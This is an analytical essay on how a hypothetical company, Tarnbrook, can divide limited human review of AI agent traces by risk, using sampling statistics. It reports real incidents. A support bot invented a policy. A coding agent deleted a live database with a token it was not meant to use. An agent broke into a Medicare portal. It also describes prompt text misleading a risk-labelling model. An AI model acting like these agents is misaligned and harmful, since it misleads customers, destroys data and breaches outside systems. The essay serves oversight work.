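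The 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. When Anthropic's researchers checked its labels by hand, it was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. One source of confusion was human-written text that didn't direct the agent, such as a message the agent was only analysing. Support tickets are full of such text. A classifier could easily count the woman with the cracked kettle lid as the human in the loop because she wrote to Tarnbrook, even though she did not supervise its agent. Human involvement fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

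The risk scores support the earlier argument about reads. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged the scores Claude gave them. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying bug fixes to live websites and 1.7 for sending meeting reminders. Retrieving records scored higher than sending reminders even though displaying a record changes nothing and a reminder, like any email, can't be unsent. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative rather than precise, but the order is plausible.

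Because the study sampled single calls, Claude judged each action without seeing what the agent did next or how several actions combined. Claude would probably have judged the change from "active" to "lapsed" to be reversible, since no email appears in the call. Tarnbrook also can't treat the share of calls as a share of runs. The kettle run contains five tool calls. If every run had five calls and at most one irreversible call, 0.8% of calls would mean 4% of runs.

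The sample also comes mostly from other kinds of work, with software engineering accounting for almost half of the calls. Customer service and sales each made up no more than a few per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The software vendor Cosmic, citing Anthropic's breakdown, gives 4.3% for sales and CRM. Agents that write to customers presumably take irreversible actions more often than agents that edit code, so the share in a support department may well be higher than 0.8%.

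### The rise of action tools

Srikumar and Nguyen support their case for closer monitoring with the rise in action tools from 27% to 65%, which they describe as a change in the tools that agents use. The figures come from Stein's study at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches AI risks, and the study's design supports only a narrower conclusion.

Stein collected programs called MCP servers, which each give agents a set of tools for one purpose, such as searching a calendar or controlling a browser. Searches of GitHub and Smithery, a registry of such servers, produced 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help remove candidates that weren't MCP servers and also dropped those without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with advanced degrees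 in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

By simple count, 36% of the tools were action tools and about half were perception tools. The 65% figure comes from weighting tools by downloads, and Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 of the servers. Those figures cover whole servers, so Stein counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server for a ticketing system contains nine tools that read tickets and one that replies to them. A thousand downloads would count as 9,000 uses of perception tools and 1,000 uses of an action tool, even if every agent only replied to tickets.

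The starting point is also slightly uncertain, because a figure caption in the institute's own summary of Stein's work gives 24% instead of 27%. The difference hardly changes the trend. Among servers published by registered companies, the rise was even steeper, from 21% to 71%. The growth came mainly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Stein warns that the downloads might mostly reflect developers trying out tools, and that they exclude many servers that companies host remotely.

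So the study is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things. It doesn't show that 65% of agents' calls change something, let alone have external effects. It counts editing a file on a programmer's own computer as an action, just like a bank transfer. Stein suggests that future versions should separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequence, which would bring the categories closer to those a reviewer needs. Tools for more serious actions already appear to be getting more common. The number of public servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

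### Incidents in the three systems

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 known cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, and a list of incidents can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well. The individual cases are more useful than the total for testing a classification of actions.

The ticketing case comes from Cursor itself. In April 2025, customers found that the editor logged them out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam" saying that this was expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email presented a limit of one device per subscription as a security feature. Sam was an AI support bot, and the policy didn't exist. The story spread among programmers,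 some of whom said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and co-founder Michael Truell publicly apologised for the bot's incorrect answer.

Answering customers was the bot's job, so it needed very little permission to do this. A classification by permission would have ranked these runs near the bottom. Its actions would have appeared in a trace as ordinary replies, without errors, refunds or deleted data. But the replies had an external effect, and although Truell could correct the false statement, customers had already read it. Cursor also has an internal help desk, which its chief executive says handles 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). An invented policy there would mislead an employee, who could easily check with a coworker.

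In the infrastructure case, PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, which deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Most of the published details come from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers.

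The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token stored elsewhere in the system and used it to delete the data. Nothing restricted what the token could do, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports instead that PocketOS had given the agent access through the token. In either version, the agent could do whatever the token allowed, which was much more than its routine task required. Its instructions told it not to run destructive commands unasked, but nothing in the system enforced them. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

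In this case, the name of a deletion tool would at least have alerted a reviewer, but it would not have shown that the data was live or that the backups would be deleted too. When Crane's team questioned the agent, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Even the full arguments might not have helped, because they identified the storage volume by a code. A reviewer would have had to know how Railway shared volumes between the test and live systems.

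The agent described the deletion as irreversible, and at first it seemed to be. The Indian Express reported that PocketOS had restored only a partial backup, with significant gaps. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* later reported that the company recovered its data after two days, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* puts the disruption at more than 30 hours. So the deletion was reversible, but only slowly and after serious harm to PocketOS's customers. A yes-or-no label for reversibility would have been misleading both before and after the recovery. Other companies may not recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly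 wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

The PocketOS deletion was also a CRM incident, because the database held the rental businesses' customer records. Some of those businesses couldn't find the bookings of people who had arrived to collect a car. The businesses hadn't run the agent or chosen its permissions, so for PocketOS these effects were external. None of the accounts of the incident mentions a CRM tool. The agent deleted a storage volume that held the customer records. A company that sorted its runs by the system each tool belongs to would have filed this one under infrastructure and missed the effect on customers.

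The case is less helpful for judging everyday CRM mistakes, such as a wrong phone number or an incorrectly merged account, which seldom make the news. To judge those, Tarnbrook has to check its own systems for how many records the agent changed, whether the CRM kept the old values, and whether the change triggered a message to a customer.

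## Why these actions deserve more review

A purely random 1% sample of Tarnbrook's runs would include about one run a week in which an agent changed infrastructure from an administrator account. The argument for reading more of these runs, and more of those that affect customers, goes as follows:

1. Reviewers can't read every trace, so each one they read leaves another unread.
2. The value of reading a trace is the chance that the run contains a fault, times the chance that the reviewer recognises it, times the loss that the company avoids by finding it at that point.
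3. Wide permissions and external effects usually raise the loss that the company can avoid.
4. Reviewers should therefore read runs with wide permissions or external effects more often than other runs.

The first premise is plainly true at Tarnbrook, where reviewers can read 600 of 60,000 traces. The second can be written as *V* = *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the chance of a fault, *r* the chance of recognising it and *L* the loss avoided. Here are invented figures for two kinds of run:

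| Run | Chance of a fault | Chance of recognising it | Loss avoided | Value of reading the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only run | 2% | 80% | €5 | €0.08 |
| Administrator change | 0.5% | 60% | €20,000 | €60 |

In the read-only run, the agent might look up a delivery date and give a colleague the wrong one. The administrator change is less likely to contain a fault, and a reviewer is more likely to miss one, but reading its trace is still worth 750 times as much because the avoidable loss is so much larger. The two traces would be equally worth reading only if that loss fell from €20,000 to about €27, so the ranking doesn't depend on precise estimates.

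The €60 is an average. Three out of 1,000 such readings would save €20,000 each, and the rest would save nothing. Even if Tarnbrook's reviewers read all 100 runs in stratum D every week, they would catch a fault only about once every three weeks, and a manager could easily conclude that they were wasting their time.

Administrator traces may also take longer to read. If a read-only trace takes two minutes and an administrator trace takes 40, an hour of reading is worth €2.40 for read-only traces and €90 for administrator traces. The ratio falls from 750 to about 38, which is still large.

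The third premise includes the word "usually" because it has exceptions. An administrator account lets a mistake reach more systems, and an external effect may cause damage that the company can't repair by itself. But a thank-you email to a customer also has an external effect, and it can do almost no harm. The premise supports reading a larger share of the runs in these groups, but it doesn't imply that all of them are dangerous.

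### Loss avoided and loss suffered

The last factor in the formula is the loss that Tarnbrook avoids because someone read the trace. It can be much smaller than the loss from the fault, and it depends on when the reviewer reads the trace and whether anyone would have noticed the fault anyway.

Suppose an infrastructure agent changes a setting and the shop stops adding delivery charges to orders from Spain. This costs Tarnbrook €1,000 a day, and its accountants would notice after 21 days. A reviewer who finds the fault after one day saves €20,000. Finding it after eight days saves €13,000, and after 21 days saves nothing. With the other figures unchanged, the value of reading the trace falls from €60 to €39 and then to zero.

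Among the D runs, reviewers should pay particular attention to changes whose effects stay hidden, such as changes to backups, access rights and security settings. If an agent switches off the nightly backups, the change may go unnoticed until Tarnbrook needs a backup, so a reviewer can help by catching it earlier. Review adds little when a serious fault is obvious. Taking the whole shop offline might cost more, but staff and customers will notice within minutes, whether or not anyone reads the trace.

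### Approval beforehand and review afterwards

One objection is that reading the trace of an irreversible action comes too late, since a reviewer can't unsend an email. On this view, a person should approve an action that serious before the agent carries it out.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends this for the most serious actions. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by their impact and reversibility:

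| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds, and its operators know about it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person to agree |

A program between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers, so the agent can't skip the approval step. Automatic filters first remove requests that clearly break a policy. The approver then receives a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the likely impact and a history of the run. If the approver doesn't respond in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The system logs each decision with the approver's name, the reason and the time.

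At Tarnbrook, ticket notes would be autonomous, CRM edits would fall under "notify", and the 1,000 weekly runs in strata C and D would need approval. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests a stricter baseline in which only read-only operations run without approval, a single reviewer approves low-risk writes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Tarnbrook could hardly staff this, because approving the 9,000 runs in stratum B at one minute each would take 150 hours a week, and the ticket notes in stratum A are writes that would need approval too.

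AWS warns on the same page that sending every action to a person tires reviewers and leads them to approve requests without really checking them. It gives no measurements to support this, but such fatigue would reduce the value of approval. Suppose a faulty deletion costs Tarnbrook €50,000, of which €30,000 is lost before anyone could read the trace. Later review can still save the other €20,000, so with the earlier probabilities each review is worth €60. An approver who recognised the same 60% of faults before the deletions ran would save the full €50,000 each time, making each check worth €150. If a long queue of requests reduced that share to 24%, each check would be worth €60, the same as later review.

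A team can shorten the queue by approving a narrow pattern of actions in advance. Tarnbrook already does this by letting agents refund up to €50 for damaged goods without asking anyone. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command or resource, making it easy to revoke, and either excluding riskier actions or reconfirming the permission at set intervals. Someone still has to review a few of the refunds afterwards to check whether the rule works as intended.

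Later reviewers also have information that an approver lacks:

| | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the person can see | The proposed call and the steps before it | The result and any later events as well |
| What finding a fault achieves | Prevents the action | Limits the damage and helps prevent repeats |
| Delay | Every correct action waits too | None |
| If nobody is available | The action waits or stops | The damage may continue |

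The result may show, for example, that an update changed far more records than the approver expected.

Finding a fault can prevent large losses even when the action itself is irreversible. Suppose a Tarnbrook agent sends a supplier a spreadsheet with the names and addresses of 3,000 customers. If a reviewer finds this the next morning, Tarnbrook can ask the supplier to delete the file before anyone else receives it. It can also warn the customers to distrust anyone who calls about their orders, and correct the instruction that caused the mistake before the agent writes to the next supplier. *L* should include the losses that these steps prevent.

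For rare actions that do most of their damage at once, requiring approval beforehand is better than reviewing them afterwards, provided that approvers have time to think. Reviewers should still read some of the approved runs, partly to check the approvers. They can see from the log, for example, if someone approved a database change two seconds after receiving the request.

### The Medicare portal

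An incident in Australia illustrates the harm that late discovery can cause. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

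Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file on the server, and retrieved non-public data.

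| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

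Some reports date the breach to 18 June because it was still that date in the United States when the breach happened, early in the morning in Australia. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* also dates the discovery to 11 August. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents contradict this.

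Faster review could have shortened only the first 54 days. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency, and emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI's account was still incomplete after the extra month. The company said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but A News reports that it later acknowledged such access. Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to inform those affected even with partial information.

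The direct harm appears to have been small. According to KBIA, the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". But the vulnerability stayed open for about twelve weeks, and someone malicious could have used it. After OpenAI shared the details, the government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

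Also, nobody was likely to notice this fault without reading the trace. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI also missed a warning. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found the June traces only through the investigation that followed. If someone had read the Medicare trace within a few days, OpenAI would have known before the Hugging Face attack that its agents might break into outside systems when they couldn't get an answer. It is impossible to say whether OpenAI would have acted in time.

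Searching old records on this scale is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its own models, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. These figures cover all the incidents, not only the Medicare breach, and OpenAI would have had to do some of the work however quickly it had found that breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the search went back to November 2025.

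OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) describes the Australian government's decision to make companies report such incidents. By October, OpenAI was monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said this monitoring allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had also decided by then to notify those affected before it fully understood an incident, which may have contributed to the quick alert.

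### Whether a sample is enough

OpenAI could find the June breach in August because it still had the trace. If it had kept only a random 10% of its traces, it probably would not have had this one. This supports the view that companies should cover every high-risk action instead of a sample, which is a stronger position than the one defended so far.

NHIMG publishes guidance on securing the accounts that software uses. In *How do you know if AI trace sampling is creating a governance gap?*, it accepts sampling for low-risk activity but argues that high-risk actions need "complete coverage and alerting, not statistical comfort". Its main reason is that a harmful action may follow a long period of harmless ones, so a sampling rate that looks adequate on an average day can miss the harmful one. It adds that auditors generally want evidence of the event itself and won't accept a statistical estimate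 instead.

Complete coverage here means logging every high-risk action in full and setting up automatic alerts. It doesn't require a person to read every trace. Tarnbrook already keeps every C and D run in full, so it can add the alerts and still have people read only a sample of the traces.

Alerts can miss the same problems as retention rules, so people still have to read some traces. Tarnbrook's reviewers could read all 100 D runs each week, and the potential losses may well justify this. That would leave 500 readings, too few to cover all 900 C runs. If someone has to check every C run, Tarnbrook needs more reviewers or fewer such actions.

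NHIMG also defines high risk very broadly. It calls for full logging of anything that can alter records or invoke tools, and nearly every run at Tarnbrook does at least one of these. Storing all those logs may be affordable, but the definition doesn't help reviewers decide what to read first.

### Many small faults

Concentrating on dangerous actions could lead Tarnbrook to neglect small faults that cost more in total. If the read-only figures apply to all of stratum A, its 50,000 runs contain 1,000 faults a week, with avoidable losses of €5,000. The 100 runs in D contain one fault every two weeks on average, for an average loss of €10,000 a week. If each small fault cost €15 instead of €5, A's weekly losses would rise to €15,000 and exceed D's.

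This total doesn't by itself make an A trace more valuable to review than a D trace, because reviewers can't read the whole stratum. They read one trace at a time, and at €15 per fault, reading an A trace is still worth only €0.24.

The objection is much stronger if the small faults have a common cause. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 faulty runs happen because the agents misread the same table of guarantee periods. At €5 each, the error costs €2,000 a week. If it would continue for ten weeks without review, correcting it now would save €20,000. A random trace from A has a 0.8% chance of containing the error, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of recognising it, so reading the first trace is worth 0.8% × 80% × €20,000, or €128, which is more than twice the value of reading an administrator change.

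The €0.08 figure was too low because it included only the loss from the run under review, not the value of what a reviewer might learn about other runs. Tarnbrook doesn't know in advance whether a widespread error exists, but even if the chance is only one in ten, the first reading is worth almost €13. Once someone has found the error, reading another trace with the same mistake adds very little.

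A random sample of 300 from stratum A would have about an 85% chance of including such an error, so there is a good case for reading some ticket notes every week, but much less reason to read thousands. Faults in D can also share causes, which makes reading those runs more valuable.

### Harmless calls that combine into harm

A run's risk can also depend on how its calls fit together. Suppose a stranger writes to Tarnbrook pretending to be a customer who has lost access to her email. The agent looks up the customer's account, changes the email address on it and sends a password reset link. Together, these calls give the stranger control of the account, even though looking up an account is routine, changing an address is reversible, and customers ask for password links every day.

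Reading whole runs solves part of the problem, because the reviewer sees all three calls in order. But the stranger might send three separate tickets that different agents handle. The look-up would then fall in stratum A, the change of address in B and the link in C. A reviewer who opened the C run would see an ordinary link going to the address on the account.

NHIMG expects oversight to break down where several agents make calls in quick succession, because the step with the most serious consequences often isn't the first. Tarnbrook can reduce this risk by giving reviewers a list of other recent runs that concern the same customer. It could link these runs using the codes that replace email addresses in its traces, as long as a customer's code stays the same when her address changes. The company could also classify certain combinations of actions as dangerous, such as a change of address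 followed within a week by a password link. This would change which runs count as dangerous, but there would still be good reason to review those runs more often.

### Removing permissions

If wide permissions make a run dangerous, removing them may be better than watching how agents use them. Suppose that 60 of the 100 D runs only restart stopped services. Because the agent does this from an administrator account, a mistake could still delete data and cost €50,000, as in the earlier example. An account that could only restart services might limit the damage to €500.

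If 0.5% of runs have a fault, narrowing the account's access would cut the expected damage of these 60 runs from €15,000 a week to €150. Reading all 60 traces would cut it by only €3,600, because reviewers miss some faults and find others after much of the damage has happened. The narrower access also protects Tarnbrook in weeks when the reviewers are busy. Companies should narrow access first where they can.

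Removing permissions has limits, though. An agent that repairs unusual problems may need permissions that nobody can list in advance. Removing them also does little for stratum C, since a support agent that can't write to customers isn't much use. And the Medicare agent used a weakness it found in someone else's server, not permissions it had been given, so narrower accounts at OpenAI might not have stopped it, although limits on its internet access could have.

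### Wrong risk labels

All of this assumes that Tarnbrook knows which runs are dangerous. The Medicare agent's task was to look up statistics, so a company that labelled runs by task would have put this one among the safest. Labels need to reflect what the agent did, which is often unknown until the run ends.

An attacker may also try to influence the risk label. AWS warns against relying on a language model to assess risk if the model reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because that text could lead it to mark a dangerous request as safe. It recommends basing the final decision on fixed rules that combine the type of action and its target with circumstances such as the time of day, the number of recent requests and any unusual activity. A model's assessment can be an additional input, but the rules have to check it, and the rules can also be wrong.

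Suppose one in every 1,000 runs in stratum A is really an administrator change. The average value of reading an A trace would rise from €0.08 to about €0.14, which hardly affects the comparison with D. But those 50 runs would make up a third of all the administrator changes at Tarnbrook, and reviewers would almost never see them. Reading 300 random A traces a week would turn up one about every three weeks.

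Comparing the labels with other systems' records would find labelling errors faster. Tarnbrook can use software to match each refund in the payment program and each administrator command in the server logs to a run. The software can then report any refund or command that belongs to a run in stratum A or to no run. This checks every recorded refund and command without using any of the 600 readings.

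## How to divide a fixed amount of reviewing

Tarnbrook still has to decide which 600 runs its reviewers should read each week. The simplest plan is a uniform random sample, in which a program draws 600 of the 60,000 runs and every run has the same 1% chance of selection.

### What a uniform sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of all runs is faulty and reviewers notice every fault in the runs they read. A randomly drawn run is faultless with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* such runs are all faultless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

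| Faulty runs | Chance that 600 readings find at least one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | About 30,000 |

If one run in 1,000 is faulty, Tarnbrook has 60 faulty runs in the week, and its reviewers would miss all of them in more than half of weeks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to read as many runs as they normally read in five weeks.

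Reviewers can also use this formula when they find no faults. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the fault rate *p* at which a sample of *n* runs would have a 5% chance of containing no faults. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If Tarnbrook reviews 600 runs and finds no faults, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of its runs are faulty, which could still mean up to about 300 faulty runs in the week.

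An example in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in audits of listed companies, is consistent with the rule of three. An auditor who can tolerate errors in 5% of items, and finds none in a sample of 60, may conclude that the risk of an error rate above 5% is acceptably low. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%.

Finding no faults in a sample is weaker evidence if the reviewers tend to miss them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where "no serious adverse effects were seen" means little unless somebody looked for them thoroughly. If Tarnbrook's reviewers recognise 80% of faults, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%, or 375 runs.

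Neither formula includes the total number of runs. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) describes the effect of population size on the sample an auditor needs as negligible for large populations. So with 600 random readings, Tarnbrook can estimate the fault rate in six million runs about as precisely as in 60,000. But if only one run in the week did something disastrous, the chance of reading it is 1% among 60,000 runs and 0.01% among six million.

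On average, the uniform sample contains 500 runs from stratum A (ticket notes), 90 from B (reversible CRM edits), 9 from C (messages or money sent to customers) and 1 from D (infrastructure changes with administrator rights). In about 37% of weeks, it contains no D runs.

### A different rate for each stratum

Tarnbrook can instead use stratified sampling, fixing the number of runs to read in each stratum and drawing them at random. Because administrator changes and messages to customers can do more damage, the company might read 100, 150, 250 and 100 runs from the four strata.

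| Stratum | Runs | Uniform sample | Stratified sample | Chance that a run is read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.2% |
| B | 9,000 | 90 | 150 | 1.7% |
| C | 900 | 9 | 250 | 27.8% |
| D | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% |

The last column is the inclusion probability, the number of readings in the stratum divided by the number of runs.

When a run fits several strata, Tarnbrook assigns it to the most serious one. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of instruction files for agents, assigns each distinct piece of text to the rarest category it matches. Its categories range from 5,266 pieces to about 247,000. The study then draws roughly equal numbers from each category, because a simple random sample would contain almost nothing from the rare ones, and reweights the results when it describes the whole collection.

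### Neyman allocation

The numbers 100, 150, 250 and 100 are a judgement, but there is also a formula for dividing readings between strata. The statistician Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, worked out how to estimate a total with the smallest error from a fixed number of observations. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives the version for strata where every item costs the same to examine:

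*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*S*ₕ / Σ *N*ᵢ*S*ᵢ

Here *n* is the total number of readings, *n*ₕ is the number of readings from stratum *h*, *N*ₕ is the number of runs in that stratum, and *S*ₕ is the standard deviation, which measures how much those runs differ. Larger strata get more readings because they contribute more to the total. More varied strata also get more, because a few readings can't represent them well. If all the runs in a stratum were identical, one reading would be enough.

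When reviewers count faults, each run scores 1 or 0, and *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Tarnbrook has to guess the fault rates before it starts reading. The figures below for A and D come from the earlier read-only run and administrator change, and those for B and C are newly invented. The formula in the previous section gives the value of a reading, with a 60% chance of recognising a fault in D and 80% elsewhere.

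| Stratum | Expected share of faulty runs | Loss avoided per fault found | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | €5 | €0.08 |
| B | 1% | €50 | €0.40 |
| C | 1% | €500 | €4 |
| D | 0.5% | €20,000 | €60 |

On these assumptions the week contains about 1,100 faults. The next table compares five ways to use the 600 readings. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated and true number of faults, if reviewers recognise every fault.

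| Plan | A | B | C | D | Standard error, in faults | Loss avoided per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 500 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 327 | €172 |
| Neyman allocation for the number of faults | 525 | 67 | 7 | 1 | 325 | €157 |
| Neyman allocation for the total loss | 140 | 180 | 180 | 100 | 594 | €6,803 |
| Largest loss avoided | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100 | No estimate possible | €8,000 |
| Tarnbrook's choice | 100 | 150 | 250 | 100 | 703 | €7,068 |

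If Tarnbrook only wants to know how many faults there are, Neyman allocation assigns seven-eighths of the readings to ticket notes and one to infrastructure. This is hardly better than the uniform sample, because fault rates don't differ much between strata. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* examines compromises between Neyman allocation and proportional allocation, which gives each stratum its share of the population. It proves that performance changes little near the best compromise, so a company doesn't need exact guesses to get most of the benefit.

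The formula divides the readings very differently when the aim is to estimate losses in euros. Each fault is then weighted by its cost, and the formula assigns 319 readings to stratum D, which contains only 100 runs. Reviewers therefore read all 100 and apply the formula again to the other three strata.

If the aim is instead to catch damaging faults, the reviewers should read all of D and spend their remaining readings on C, because every reading in D is worth more than any in C, and every reading in C is worth more than any in B. Variation within a stratum doesn't matter here. This plan avoids the largest loss, but it leaves A and B unread, so nobody would find out if the guesses about them were wrong.

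Tarnbrook's choice keeps 88% of the largest possible saving and still covers every stratum. The plan based on total loss saves €265 less a week but has a smaller standard error, so it would be just as easy to defend. The difference is too small to matter when the losses are guesses.

Tax authorities face the same conflict between recovering money and measuring how much tax goes unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tested methods of choosing returns for the US Internal Revenue Service to audit. One method lets officials explicitly set the balance between the two aims. It could recover more revenue than the existing approach while keeping the estimate of unpaid tax unbiased (correct on average).

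Counting readings also leaves out reading time, and administrator traces take 20 times as long to read as read-only ones. When times differ this much, the general form of the rule divides each stratum's *N* × *S* by the square root of the time per reading. This would lower D's figure by a factor of about 4.5 relative to A's.

A model reviewer, a language model that reads and judges traces, can also change the division. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how to divide human reviews between two groups when a model has already judged the items. The most efficient design sends fewer human reviews to the group where the model predicts people's ratings well, and the gain is largest when the model predicts well for one group and poorly for the other. If a model's judgments of ticket notes nearly always matched the reviewers', Tarnbrook could move some of A's readings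 to other strata. But it would need human readings from every stratum to find out where the model is reliable.

### Weighting the results

Suppose Tarnbrook follows its own plan, and its reviewers find 1 fault in A, 3 in B, 5 in C and 2 in D. That makes 11 faults in 600 readings, or 1.8%. This figure is not an estimate of the company's fault rate, because A makes up five-sixths of all runs but only one-sixth of the readings.

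The correction is to count each fault as one divided by the probability that its run was selected. A run in stratum A has a 1 in 500 chance of selection, so each fault found there counts as 500.

| Stratum | Faults found | Weight | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| B | 3 | 60 | 180 |
| C | 5 | 3.6 | 18 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | | 700 |

The estimated rate is 700/60,000, or 1.2%. This uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. The estimated total is Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a faulty run and 0 for a faultless one, πᵢ is the run's inclusion probability, and the sum covers the runs that someone read. The estimator is correct on average as long as no inclusion probability is zero. For example, a faulty ticket note with an inclusion probability of 1/500 adds 500 to the total in one week out of 500 and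 nothing in the others, so it adds an average of one fault per week.

Being correct on average doesn't make the estimate reliable in any one week. If the single faulty run in A had turned out faultless, the total would have fallen to 200 and the rate to 0.3%. Luck alone can produce a difference of this size. Suppose that exactly 500 runs in A are faulty and that the results from the other strata stay the same:

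| Faults found in A | Chance | Estimated total | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 200 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 37% | 700 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 18% | 1,200 | 2.0% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1,700 or more | 2.8% or more |

A manager who saw the rate rise from 0.3% to 2.0% in consecutive weeks might start looking for a cause, although nothing had changed.

The usual confidence interval can make this worse, because it estimates the uncertainty in each stratum from the differences among the runs that reviewers read. If they read 100 runs in A and all are faultless, there are no differences, so the interval is calculated as if A certainly had no faults. Tarnbrook would then report about 200 faults with an upper limit of about 400, when the true number was 700. The rule of three avoids this mistake because, after 100 clean readings, it still allows for a fault rate of up to 3% in A, or 1,500 faulty runs.

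Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, faced a related problem in estimating how much grant money from American foundations and charities went to university research. Their tax records describe the purpose of each grant in a short text. Four automatic classifiers labelled 121,070 distinct texts, and people read a sample of 651. Koomullil used the human labels to simulate different ways of choosing texts for review. One two-stage method used a first batch of labels to predict where the classifiers were likely to be wrong, then chose later texts by both predicted error and money. With 100 texts, it reduced the typical error in the total by 42% compared with choosing by money alone. But pure Neyman allocation, which can leave some texts with almost no chance of selection, produced confidence intervals that missed the true total too often. Giving every text a minimum chance of selection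 improved the intervals.

Tarnbrook should set such a minimum too. If it cut the readings in A from 100 to 20, each fault found there would count as 2,500, and in most weeks the reviewers would find none. It can make the estimate steadier by averaging over four weeks, so that one fault in A changes the weekly figure by 125 instead of 500. It should also publish the results for each stratum separately, because they differ so much in certainty. Reviewers read all 100 runs in D, so that figure involves no sampling, while the 95% interval for A runs from about 13 faulty runs to 2,700.

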